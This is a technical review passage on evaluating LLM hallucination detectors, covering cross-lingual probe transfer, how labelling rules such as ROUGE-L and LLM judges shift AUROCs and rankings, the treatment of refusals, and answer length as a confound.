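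Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more stable because a detector chooses between two labels, while a model chooses from a large vocabulary. As evidence, they compare entropy, which measures how widely probabilities spread over the possible outputs. For Mistral-24B on questions about capitals, the entropy of the model's token probabilities rises from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. On questions about countries, the entropy of the probe's outputs rises only from 0.30 to 0.34. But a probe's outputs can have equally low entropy in Urdu and still be wrong more often, so this comparison doesn't explain why its AUROC is more stable.

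### Probes that learn from English

A service may have labelled answers only in English, but Datta and colleagues found that probes trained on English worked badly in other languages. One probe read attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on English questions about official languages, but it scored about 0.67 in German, 0.54 in Hindi and 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages together largely solved the problem. On questions about capitals, the resulting probes came within about 0.03 AUROC of those trained on the test language alone.

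How well a hallucination probe transfers between languages depends on the model and on the probe's inputs. *CrossHallu* (2026) tests transfer between English and Arabic in six models and finds it feasible for some, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. Hidden states transfer best, and token probabilities contribute least consistently.

*MultiHaluDet* (2026) tests a probe on English questions and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash translated into French, Bengali and Amharic. Each translation keeps the label of the English original. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which studies probes on text that mixes Hindi and English, describes the reported transfer as strong.

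This may not conflict with the poor transfer that Datta and colleagues found, because a translated error is still an error made in English, while a model that answers in Amharic may make different mistakes, as Llama-70B did about Irion County in Hindi. Translation keeps the facts and labels the same, which allows a controlled comparison as long as all versions of a question are together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe could learn an answer's label in English and recognise the same answer in French.

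*Multi-Hall-SA*, by Ralethe and Buys, covers English and four South African languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They insert false dates, names, numbers and places into government texts. This lets them control the type of error, but the inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes itself.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) also reports good transfer between languages, but for detectors that mark the false words within an answer, so its results can't be ranked with AUROCs for whole answers.

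### How language affects the scores

#### Token counts

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often split Bengali and Urdu words into more pieces than English ones. Datta and colleagues found more tokens per byte of text in languages where the models were less accurate. The difference per letter is even larger for Bengali, because each Bengali letter takes three bytes in the usual encoding, compared with one for an unaccented English letter.

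Perplexity can understate a model's uncertainty when an answer is split into more tokens. Suppose a model gives the first token of a town's name a probability of 0.5 and each later token 0.99. The perplexity is 1.42 if the name has two tokens but 1.10 if it has eight, although the model is equally unsure which town to name. In Urdu, the wider spread of token probabilities has the opposite effect and raises perplexity. A threshold chosen in English may therefore be too strict or too lenient in other languages.

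#### Comparing answers in different languages

Models often reply in English to questions in other languages, so Datta and colleagues wrote prompts in each language. Without such prompts, ten samples might contain the name "Mertzon" six times in English and four times in Hindi script. Lexical similarity would treat the two spellings as different words. If semantic entropy put them in separate clusters, the entropy would be 0.67, although all ten answers agree.

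An inference model trained on English is poorly suited to grouping such answers. Datta and colleagues instead used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages in a shared space, and grouped answers whose similarity exceeded 0.75. This method can match a name across scripts, but similarity is a looser test than mutual implication, so two long sentences that name different towns might end up in the same cluster.

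#### Labels

The same problems affect the labels. Datta and colleagues marked an answer to a factual question correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. This rule agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of the cases they checked in English and more than 88% in the other languages. A name can have several accepted spellings in another script, but the rule accepts only the one in the reference answer.

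Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.85, half the answers are wrong, and label errors are random. The measured AUROC would be 0.82 if 5% of the labels were wrong and 0.77 if 12% were. That difference is as large as the probe's drop in AUROC on capitals from English to Bengali, so label errors may explain some of the drop.

Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. If a model answers a Hindi question correctly in English, the labeling rule marks the answer wrong. A detector that gives high risk scores to answers in the wrong language would then get credit for catching a hallucination.

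#### More wrong answers

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but combining languages with different base rates can inflate it. On capitals, Llama-8B gets 26% of the answers wrong in English and 72% wrong in Urdu. With equal numbers of answers from both, a detector that only identified the language could reach an AUROC of 0.73, much like a probe that has learned only the topic. Datta and colleagues avoid this by testing each language separately. Li and colleagues report single figures for Belebele, which could be inflated in this way if they sampled several languages.

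The base rate also affects how useful a detector with a good AUROC is to an operator. Suppose a detector withholds 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both languages. With Llama-8B's error rates, about 12% of the answers users still see would be wrong in English, and 49% in Urdu.

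## How answers are labelled right or wrong

The same detector scores can produce a different AUROC if researchers change how they label the answers. Labelling rules sometimes mark correct answers as wrong because of their language or length. These errors are more common on some datasets than on others, so they can change how detectors rank.

### Counting shared words

As a labelling rule, ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference. Suppose this sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $r$. Precision is $L/m$, recall is $L/r$, and most papers use their harmonic mean:

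$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2L}{m+r}.$$

If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", then $L = 1$, $m = 6$ and $r = 1$. The F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29, so a rule with a threshold of 0.3 marks this correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, this threshold marks every answer longer than five words as a hallucination.

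An answer's label can also depend on whether the rule requires a score of at least 0.5 or more than 0.5. "It is Paris" scores exactly 0.5, so it passes the first version and fails the second. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists papers that use each version.

ROUGE-L can also accept wrong answers. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), a model gives the length of a television season as "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the answer scores 0.5.

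Two variants penalise long answers less. SQuAD F1 counts shared words in any order and ignores "a", "an" and "the". That leaves five words in the sentence about Paris and raises its score to 0.33, which passes a threshold of 0.3. ROUGE-L recall ignores the length of the answer, so any answer containing "Paris" scores 1, even "Paris, Lyon or Marseille".

### Comparing meanings

Other rules use a language model to compare the answer with the reference. BLEURT is a small model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two texts. SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and researchers measure the angle between the two lists. Both produce a score, so researchers still have to choose a threshold.

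An LLM judge gives a verdict directly, based on the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Farquhar and colleagues ask the judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. Janiak and colleagues ask it to choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and include solved examples in the prompt. In one example, the reference is just "Robert Downey Jr." and the answer labelled correct is a full sentence about the actor's role.

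The table shows how rules from several papers would treat "The capital of France is Paris".

| Paper | Labelling rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | wrong |
| Chen and colleagues, second rule | SentenceBERT similarity above 0.9 | depends on the similarity score |
| Du and colleagues | BLEURT above 0.5 | depends on the BLEURT score |
| Hu and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.7 or BLEURT above 0.5 | depends on the BLEURT score |
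| Janiak and colleagues | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | wrong |
| Farquhar and colleagues, short answers | SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3 | right |
| Datta and colleagues | answer contains the reference | right |
| Li and colleagues | LLM judge | almost certainly right |

### Changing only the rule

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors with seven labelling rules. The tests covered four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Changing only the labelling rule changed both the detectors' AUROCs and their ranking. The results for sequence probability, perplexity and probes changed the most.

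Four people labelled each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which rules to trust. The labels from an LLM judge and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, matched the human labels best. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Detector rankings were also more consistent under these three rules than under the others.

The best thresholds for ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT differed by task and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. Santilli and colleagues asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which lowers an answer's score when the reference is only one or two words long. A poor threshold can give nearly every answer the same label. A researcher who applies one threshold to several datasets may therefore label one dataset well and another badly, and this alone could change the detectors' ranking.

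The people who labelled the answers were told to compare each one with the reference and not to use their own knowledge. Their labels therefore measure whether a rule recognises a match with the reference, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing the rule that favours it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, counted how often each of 14 methods reached the top three on question-answering datasets. Perplexity did so 12.5% of the time when averaged over several LLM judges, and 44% of the time under whichever rule favoured it most. For a detector that uses only the least probable token in the answer, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%.

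### Rescoring detectors with a judge

Janiak and colleagues labelled the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with prompts that contained no passage. The two methods gave very different accuracy rates. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge's labels were right, ROUGE-L mislabelled at least four in five of the correct answers as wrong.

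With Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. The drop is 31% relative to the starting score. With Llama on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy, so ROUGE-L doesn't always make detectors look better than they are.

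The results also show whether the labelling rule affects agreement between datasets. The table gives newly calculated rank correlations between datasets for the six main detectors.

| Tested model | Datasets compared | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open and SQuAD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open and TriviaQA | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD and TriviaQA | 0.54 | 1.00 |
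| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open and SQuAD | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Open and TriviaQA | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD and TriviaQA | −0.67 | 0.26 |

With the judge's labels, Llama's detectors rank in the same order on all three datasets, and Mistral's rankings agree more closely in every comparison. The average correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.75. Part of the apparent difference between these datasets therefore came from the labelling rule.

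The form of the answers probably explains much of this. When Janiak and colleagues added five example questions with short answers to the prompt, the share of Mistral's NQ-Open answers that ROUGE-L labelled correct rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the judge's figure changed little. The average correlation between datasets was then 0.59 under ROUGE-L and 0.74 under the judge. Asking for short answers in the right format therefore recovers much of the agreement, even without a better labelling rule.

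These correlations rest on only six detectors. Also, none of the 216 AUROCs in the two full tables is below 0.5, although several are very close to it. Janiak and colleagues may have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than chance, as Li and colleagues appear to have done. Perplexity with Mistral is a likely case, because Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity and ROUGE-L tended to mark long answers wrong. Its published AUROC of 0.852 could originally have been 0.148. If so, perplexity was less misleading under the judge's labels than under ROUGE-L's, even though the published figures show a fall.

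### How well the rules agree with people

Janiak and colleagues also had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 between the people and the judge but only 0.14 between the people and ROUGE-L.

However, the researchers deliberately chose many of the 200 answers from cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, to study where ROUGE-L fails. This makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample.

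One passage in the paper also contradicts its table by saying that ROUGE-L has "high precision" but misses many errors. In the table, ROUGE-L has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96, so it flagged nearly all the wrong answers but also many right ones. The published version corrects this mistake in one place but repeats it in the next paragraph. The judge's recall was also 0.96, so it did better only by rejecting fewer right answers. Its precision was still only 0.74, meaning that people accepted about a quarter of the answers it had marked wrong.

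How well automatic measures of hallucination agree with people also varies by dataset. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these measures with human labels on conversations and questions with supplied text. Most agreed poorly with people and with one another. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets from a dialogue benchmark. It scored only 0.53, about what random labels would get, on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies true and false answers. GPT-4 had the best average, at 0.74, but scored only 0.66 on the same HaluEval questions.

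### True details and missing names

An LLM judge's instructions determine how it labels an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine", a judge instructed to check for unsupported claims would mark the answer wrong, while one instructed to check for false claims would mark it right.

Valjakka and colleagues tested this difference on 900 answers from three models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Human annotators first compared each answer with the reference and could look up any claim the reference didn't settle. They marked an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81.

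The researchers then gave LLM judges two kinds of instructions, one asking whether the reference supported the answer and the other asking whether the answer was factually correct. For most combinations of judge and tested model, the judge agreed better with people and wrongly rejected fewer answers when given the second kind. Automated labels still agreed with people much less than the two people agreed with each other.

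A similar problem arises when the reference list lacks one of the names for the right answer. TriviaQA includes alternative names from Wikipedia for many answers, but a list can be incomplete, or researchers may use only its first entry. If the list has "Samuel Clemens" but not "Mark Twain", a model that answers "Mark Twain" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0. If it gives that name in all ten samples, semantic entropy is also 0. The answer then looks like a confident error, although the model is right and the detector is correct to give it a low risk score.

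An LLM judge may be able to identify both names as the same man. Li and colleagues also give their judge every acceptable answer in the dataset. But an instruction to compare only the given texts could still lead a judge to reject the name. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking people to check answers that the rule marked wrong but the model gave in every sample.

### Refusals

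A model that answers "I don't know" has not made a false claim, but researchers label such answers differently. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, Li and colleagues drop them, and *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers.

Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, which affects some datasets more than others. With examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions but only 95 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions. Under this rule, refusals therefore make up about 27% of the hallucinations on NQ-Open and 8% on TriviaQA. The prompt also affects the number of refusals. Without the examples, the model refused only 139 NQ-Open questions.

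Suppose a sampling-based detector has an AUROC of 0.80 at telling false answers from right ones. The model refuses consistently, so the detector gives refusals low risk scores. A refusal outscores a right answer 20% of the time, and a false answer outscores a refusal 95% of the time. With the NQ-Open figures, the three treatments give these AUROCs:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | AUROC |
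|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Dropped | – | 0.80 |
| Right answers | 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95 | 0.86 |

A probe that gave refusals high scores would instead benefit from the first treatment. Two papers could therefore rank the detector and the probe in opposite orders, even with identical answers and scores. For a service meant to catch false statements, dropping refusals makes the most sense, because users can already see that the model hasn't answered.

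### How label errors change AUROC

Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share labelled right that really are right. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

When some labels are mistaken, the measured AUROC depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 and 10% of labels are wrong at random. If half the answers are wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.78. If only a tenth are wrong, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, about 1% of those labelled right are actually wrong, and the measured AUROC is 0.67.

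Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors related to a detector's scores, unlike random errors, can favour one detector over another. Their main example is answer length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares random errors with more realistic ones on a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents. Flipping 15% of the labels at random made detectors look worse than they were, because it also changed the labels of easy cases that they would have judged correctly.

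LLM judges make systematic mistakes. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. The labels agreed for 95.3% of the answers, but the judge rejected 8.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.5% of the incorrect ones. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. Labelling them wrong favours detectors that give such answers high risk scores, as happens with correct answers in an unexpected language. The true agreement rate is probably lower than 95.3%, because the researchers had first discarded answers that the judge called hallucinated but then accepted on a second check.

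#### When a rule fails on one dataset

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on compressed versions of two models with 3 billion parameters, using different rules to label answers on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA rule compared the words of each answer with the dataset's true and false options. It marked about 60% of answers as right, which Mittal and Mittal consider implausibly high for such small models. They attribute the low AUROCs to this rule, but they had no human labels to check this.

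The TriviaQA labels look just as doubtful. The rule used for TriviaQA, based on exact matches and word overlap, accepted only 12 of 200 answers from one model and 5 of 200 from the other. The judge in the study by Janiak and colleagues accepted about 71% of a larger Llama model's answers to TriviaQA questions. Differences in model size and compression are unlikely to explain such a gap, so the rule may have rejected many correct answers because of their form. Poor labels on either dataset could account for part of the difference between them.

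#### Checking the labels

Labels supplied with a dataset also need checking. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people re-examined 26 HaluEval answers on which two LLM judges had both disagreed with the dataset's label, and agreed with the judges on 24. After further corrections, 28 of the 240 labels in the test had changed. GPT-6's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.3%, overtaking JEV, the paper's own judge, which rose from 87.5% to 95.8%. However, JEV had originally led by only two answers, and checking mainly the cases where both judges disagreed with the label was bound to raise their accuracy.

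Relying on a single judge also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a detector's AUROC varied with the choice of judge and prompt, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as the sampling error on TruthfulQA's small test set. They suggest calculating AUROC with each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little more. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting hedged answers, so researchers still need human labels for a random sample from each dataset.

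## The effect of answer length

Labelling rules based on word overlap with a reference answer tend to mark long answers wrong, and many detectors give long answers high risk scores. When a test combines the two, a detector can reach a high AUROC without recognising false answers. Answer length varies with the dataset and the prompt, so this effect can also change the ranking of detectors.

### How length enters a detector's score

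A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as answers get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. The longer answer therefore gets a much higher risk score, even though its tokens are just as probable. Perplexity removes this difference by averaging over tokens, but the average can hide one improbable word among many predictable ones.

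The table shows four ways to score the same answers. The last column is the sequence-probability score minus 0.105 for each token, the amount a token with probability 0.9 adds to that score.

| Tokens in the answer | Sequence probability, −ln p | Perplexity | Lowest token probability | Length trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 at 0.9 | 2.11 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
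| 3 at 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.05 | 3.19 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

The last answer might be a fluent sentence with a guessed date. Perplexity rates it as safer than the 3-token answer above it.

A detector can avoid this by using only the least confident part of an answer, as *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) does. But longer answers have more chances to contain an improbable token. If 2% of harmless tokens have a very low probability, 6% of 3-token answers contain at least one such token, compared with 33% of 20-token answers. The detector in *Lowest Span Confidence* depends less on length than one based on the least probable word, but it still raises more false alarms on the longest answers.

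Perplexity doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers to translation, summarization and mathematics tasks. As answers got longer, the risk score from sequence probability rose, while perplexity fell, probably because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. The researchers corrected for length by fitting a straight line to the scores and lengths, then using each score's distance from the line, much like the last column of the table.

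The detector that Li and colleagues call "length-normalised entropy" divides by length only when the program falls back on the single tested answer, as it probably did for Qwen3-8B on most datasets. Its change in rank between Llama and Qwen models may therefore come partly from a change of formula.

### When the labels also depend on length

Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors can favour one detector over another by grouping the pairs of answers compared in the measured AUROC according to their true labels. As before, $A$ is the detector's true AUROC, $a$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ is the share marked right that really are right. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the pairs divide as follows.

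| The answer marked right is really | The answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the second scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | $ab$ | $A$ |
| right | right | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives the earlier formula for random errors. If most labels of each kind are right, these errors move every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the detectors keep their order, though chance can still reorder them when the number of answers is limited.

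When the same factor affects both the errors and the scores, the chances in the last column differ from detector to detector. Suppose two answers are right, but the rule accepts the short one and mistakenly rejects the long one. A detector that ignores length gives the long answer the higher score half the time. A detector that penalises length almost always gives it the higher score, and the test counts this as a success because the rule rejected the long answer.

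Santilli and colleagues conclude that a detector's measured AUROC exceeds its true AUROC when the labeling rule tends to accept answers that the detector rates as safe. Their derivation supports only the claim that the measured AUROC exceeds what random labeling errors would produce. If many labels are mistaken and the bias shared by the rule and the detector is slight, the measured AUROC can still be below the true value. The ranking of detectors can change in either case.

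#### A test that length wins

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each group are wrong. Length then doesn't predict which answers are wrong. A rule based on shared words labels the short answers correctly but marks every long answer as wrong.

| Length | Really right | Really wrong | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Long | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

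One detector counts words. It gives the same score to the 25 answers marked right and the 25 short answers marked wrong, and higher scores to the 50 long answers, which are all marked wrong. Its AUROC is (25 × 0.5 + 50 × 1)/75, or 0.83.

A second detector ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Of the 75 answers marked wrong, 50 are wrong and 25 are right, so its measured AUROC is (50 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.50)/75, or 0.70.

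| Detector | True labels | Rule that rejects long answers | Same number of errors, made at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Ignores length | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both rules mislabel 25 right answers, but only the rule that rejects long answers puts the word counter first.

Trained detectors can learn the same bias. A probe trained on labels that mark long answers as wrong can score well by recognising length if the test uses the same kind of labels.

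Factors other than length may also affect both a detector's score and the correctness label it is tested against. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words can make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Using the same model as judge and detector carries a similar risk, because it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

### Detectors that use only length

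Janiak and colleagues measured the correlation between detectors' scores and answer length. For EigenScore, which compares the activations of sampled answers, it was 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 with Mistral-7B. For semantic entropy, it was 0.44 with Llama and 0.63 with Mistral. For perplexity, it was 0.84 with Llama but −0.42 with Mistral, so a rule that rejects long answers would help perplexity on one model and hurt it on the other.

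They also tested three detectors that use only length: the length of the answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the spread (standard deviation) of those ten lengths. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. "With examples" means that the prompt included five questions with short answers.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Llama, judge, with examples | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Mistral, judge, with examples |
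|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Average length of samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.635 |

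With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beats every other detector on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranks first when the prompt has no examples. Length still does better than chance, and when the prompt has examples, the average length of Mistral's samples beats EigenScore.

The spread of lengths nearly matches semantic entropy on Llama with examples (0.751 against 0.773) but is far behind on Mistral (0.610 against 0.732). The spread is also a crude measure of disagreement, because ten identical answers have a spread of zero, while ten different names usually vary in length.

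Answer length may predict hallucinations partly because these tests count refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer" is longer than most correct answers. But when Mistral's prompt included examples, it refused only 11 TriviaQA questions, and answer length still predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.729.

Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. Their length-only detectors did well under rules based on words or text similarity but ranked last when a language model labelled the answers. Janiak and colleagues found similar results for Llama with examples, where answer length ranked second to last of nine detectors, but on Mistral it ranked fifth.

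The prompts may explain part of the difference. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a model could give just a name when it was sure and add qualifications when it wasn't. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which probably made answers more similar in length.

### The repetition experiment

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding facts. They report that AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose on every dataset.

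| Dataset | No repetition | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

They don't name the detector, but it is probably perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's results without examples in the prompt. However, the starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, while perplexity's AUROC on SQuAD is 0.516 in their main results. No other detector there has 0.842, so one of the two SQuAD figures may be a mistake.

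Repeating an answer can change its label because ROUGE-L penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.5 and passes the threshold of 0.3. Repeated once, it scores 0.29 and fails. The answer "Paris" still passes after four repetitions, with a score of 0.33. Repetition therefore leaves mostly very short answers marked correct, and a detector that responds to length can easily identify them.

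It is less clear whether the detector appeared to get better or worse. If Janiak and colleagues reversed perplexity's scores for Mistral, as they may have done in their main tests, the AUROC on NQ-Open before reversal fell from 0.148 to 0.036. They also don't say whether they recalculated the detector's scores on the repeated text. The experiment shows that ROUGE-L labels are easy to manipulate, but not that repetition improves the detector.

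### When length is a real sign of error

Longer answers can contain more errors because they make more claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is fully right only about 60% of the time.

In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues varied the instructions about answer length. They appear to have used Mistral on TriviaQA, judging by the accuracy figures. They don't give the unit of length, but the lengths seem to be in characters.

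| Instruction | Average length, right answers | Average length, wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 29.5 | 65.7 | 69.7% |
| In few words | 28.7 | 60.3 | 69.8% |
| No instruction about length | 104.2 | 140.7 | 63.4% |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196.9 | 197.1 | 60.4% |

Accuracy was lower when the model wrote longer answers. But with the last instruction, right and wrong answers had almost the same average and quartile lengths, so a detector could hardly have used length to distinguish them. A limit on output length may have cut off many of these answers.

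In the main text, Janiak and colleagues call length a contributing cause of hallucination, but in an appendix they write that it is not a direct cause. The appendix is more convincing because their experiment can't isolate the effect of length. Instructing the model to give more detail changes what it claims as well as how much it writes.

Their test with ambiguous questions also suggests that answers can be longer because the question is harder. They rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be less direct, for example by replacing "capital" with "main administrative centre". The average length of wrong answers rose from 66 to 84 and that of right answers from 29 to 48, while accuracy fell from 66% to 56%.

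The relationship can be even stronger in mathematics, where harder problems often need more steps. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 for output length on open-ended competition problems. According to the paper, length bias in the labels is unlikely to explain these results. On multiple-choice questions, the range was only 0.521 to 0.798. The values for some models may still be inflated, because the grader marked answers wrong when it couldn't match them to an option, and those answers tended to be longer.

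A detector that seems to measure something else can also be measuring length indirectly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". With Qwen3-8B on the mathematics dataset MATH-500, this count had an AUROC of 0.807. After a correction for output length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, so the count had worked only because longer outputs contain more hedging words.

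Removing length from every score would discard useful information on some tasks. Vashurin and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and quality in translation, where the input largely determines how long the output is. On grade-school mathematics problems, longer answers were less accurate, while longer summaries were slightly better supported by the source. For mathematics and summaries, they therefore use

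$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(|y|) - \hat{q}(|y|),$$

where $u(y)$ is the original risk score, $\hat{u}(|y|)$ is the score predicted from length alone, and $\hat{q}(|y|)$ is the quality predicted from length alone. Subtracting $\hat{q}$ raises the risk score at lengths where quality is usually low. It requires labelled answers, and if these labels have a length bias, the correction builds that bias into the detector.

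### Long answers and reasoning traces

Researchers have to decide how many errors make a long answer wrong as a whole. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compares 46 detectors on three models and four datasets, using token count as a baseline to check whether the other detectors add anything beyond length.

In the RAGTruth dataset, a single unsupported passage makes an answer count as an error. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing one, 23% of five-sentence answers count as errors, compared with 40% of ten-sentence answers.

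The scoring rule for another dataset, LongWiki, can penalise short answers instead. It combines the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32. Agnimo and colleagues count an answer as an error if it scores below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error, while one with 40 claims, half of them unsupported, scores 0.56 and passes.

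A detector that gives long answers high risk scores could therefore do well on RAGTruth and badly on LongWiki without checking any claim. Agnimo and colleagues found that rankings varied substantially between datasets and models, although several weak detectors consistently ranked near the bottom. The two labelling rules may have contributed to this variation, but the datasets also differ in whether they supply a passage.

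Reasoning adds another kind of length, because a model may write hundreds of words before a one-word answer. *U-Space* (2026) compares these reasoning traces on four datasets, pooling results from three models. The median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the lengths overlapped heavily. Typical trace length also differed between models on TriviaQA. In pooled results, length can therefore partly indicate which model wrote an answer, which could improve a detector's score if one model makes more mistakes.

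*U-Space* also tests length directly by lengthening the reasoning without adding useful information, while keeping the question and final answer fixed. Some uncertainty scores rise and others fall, depending on how they combine the values for individual tokens.

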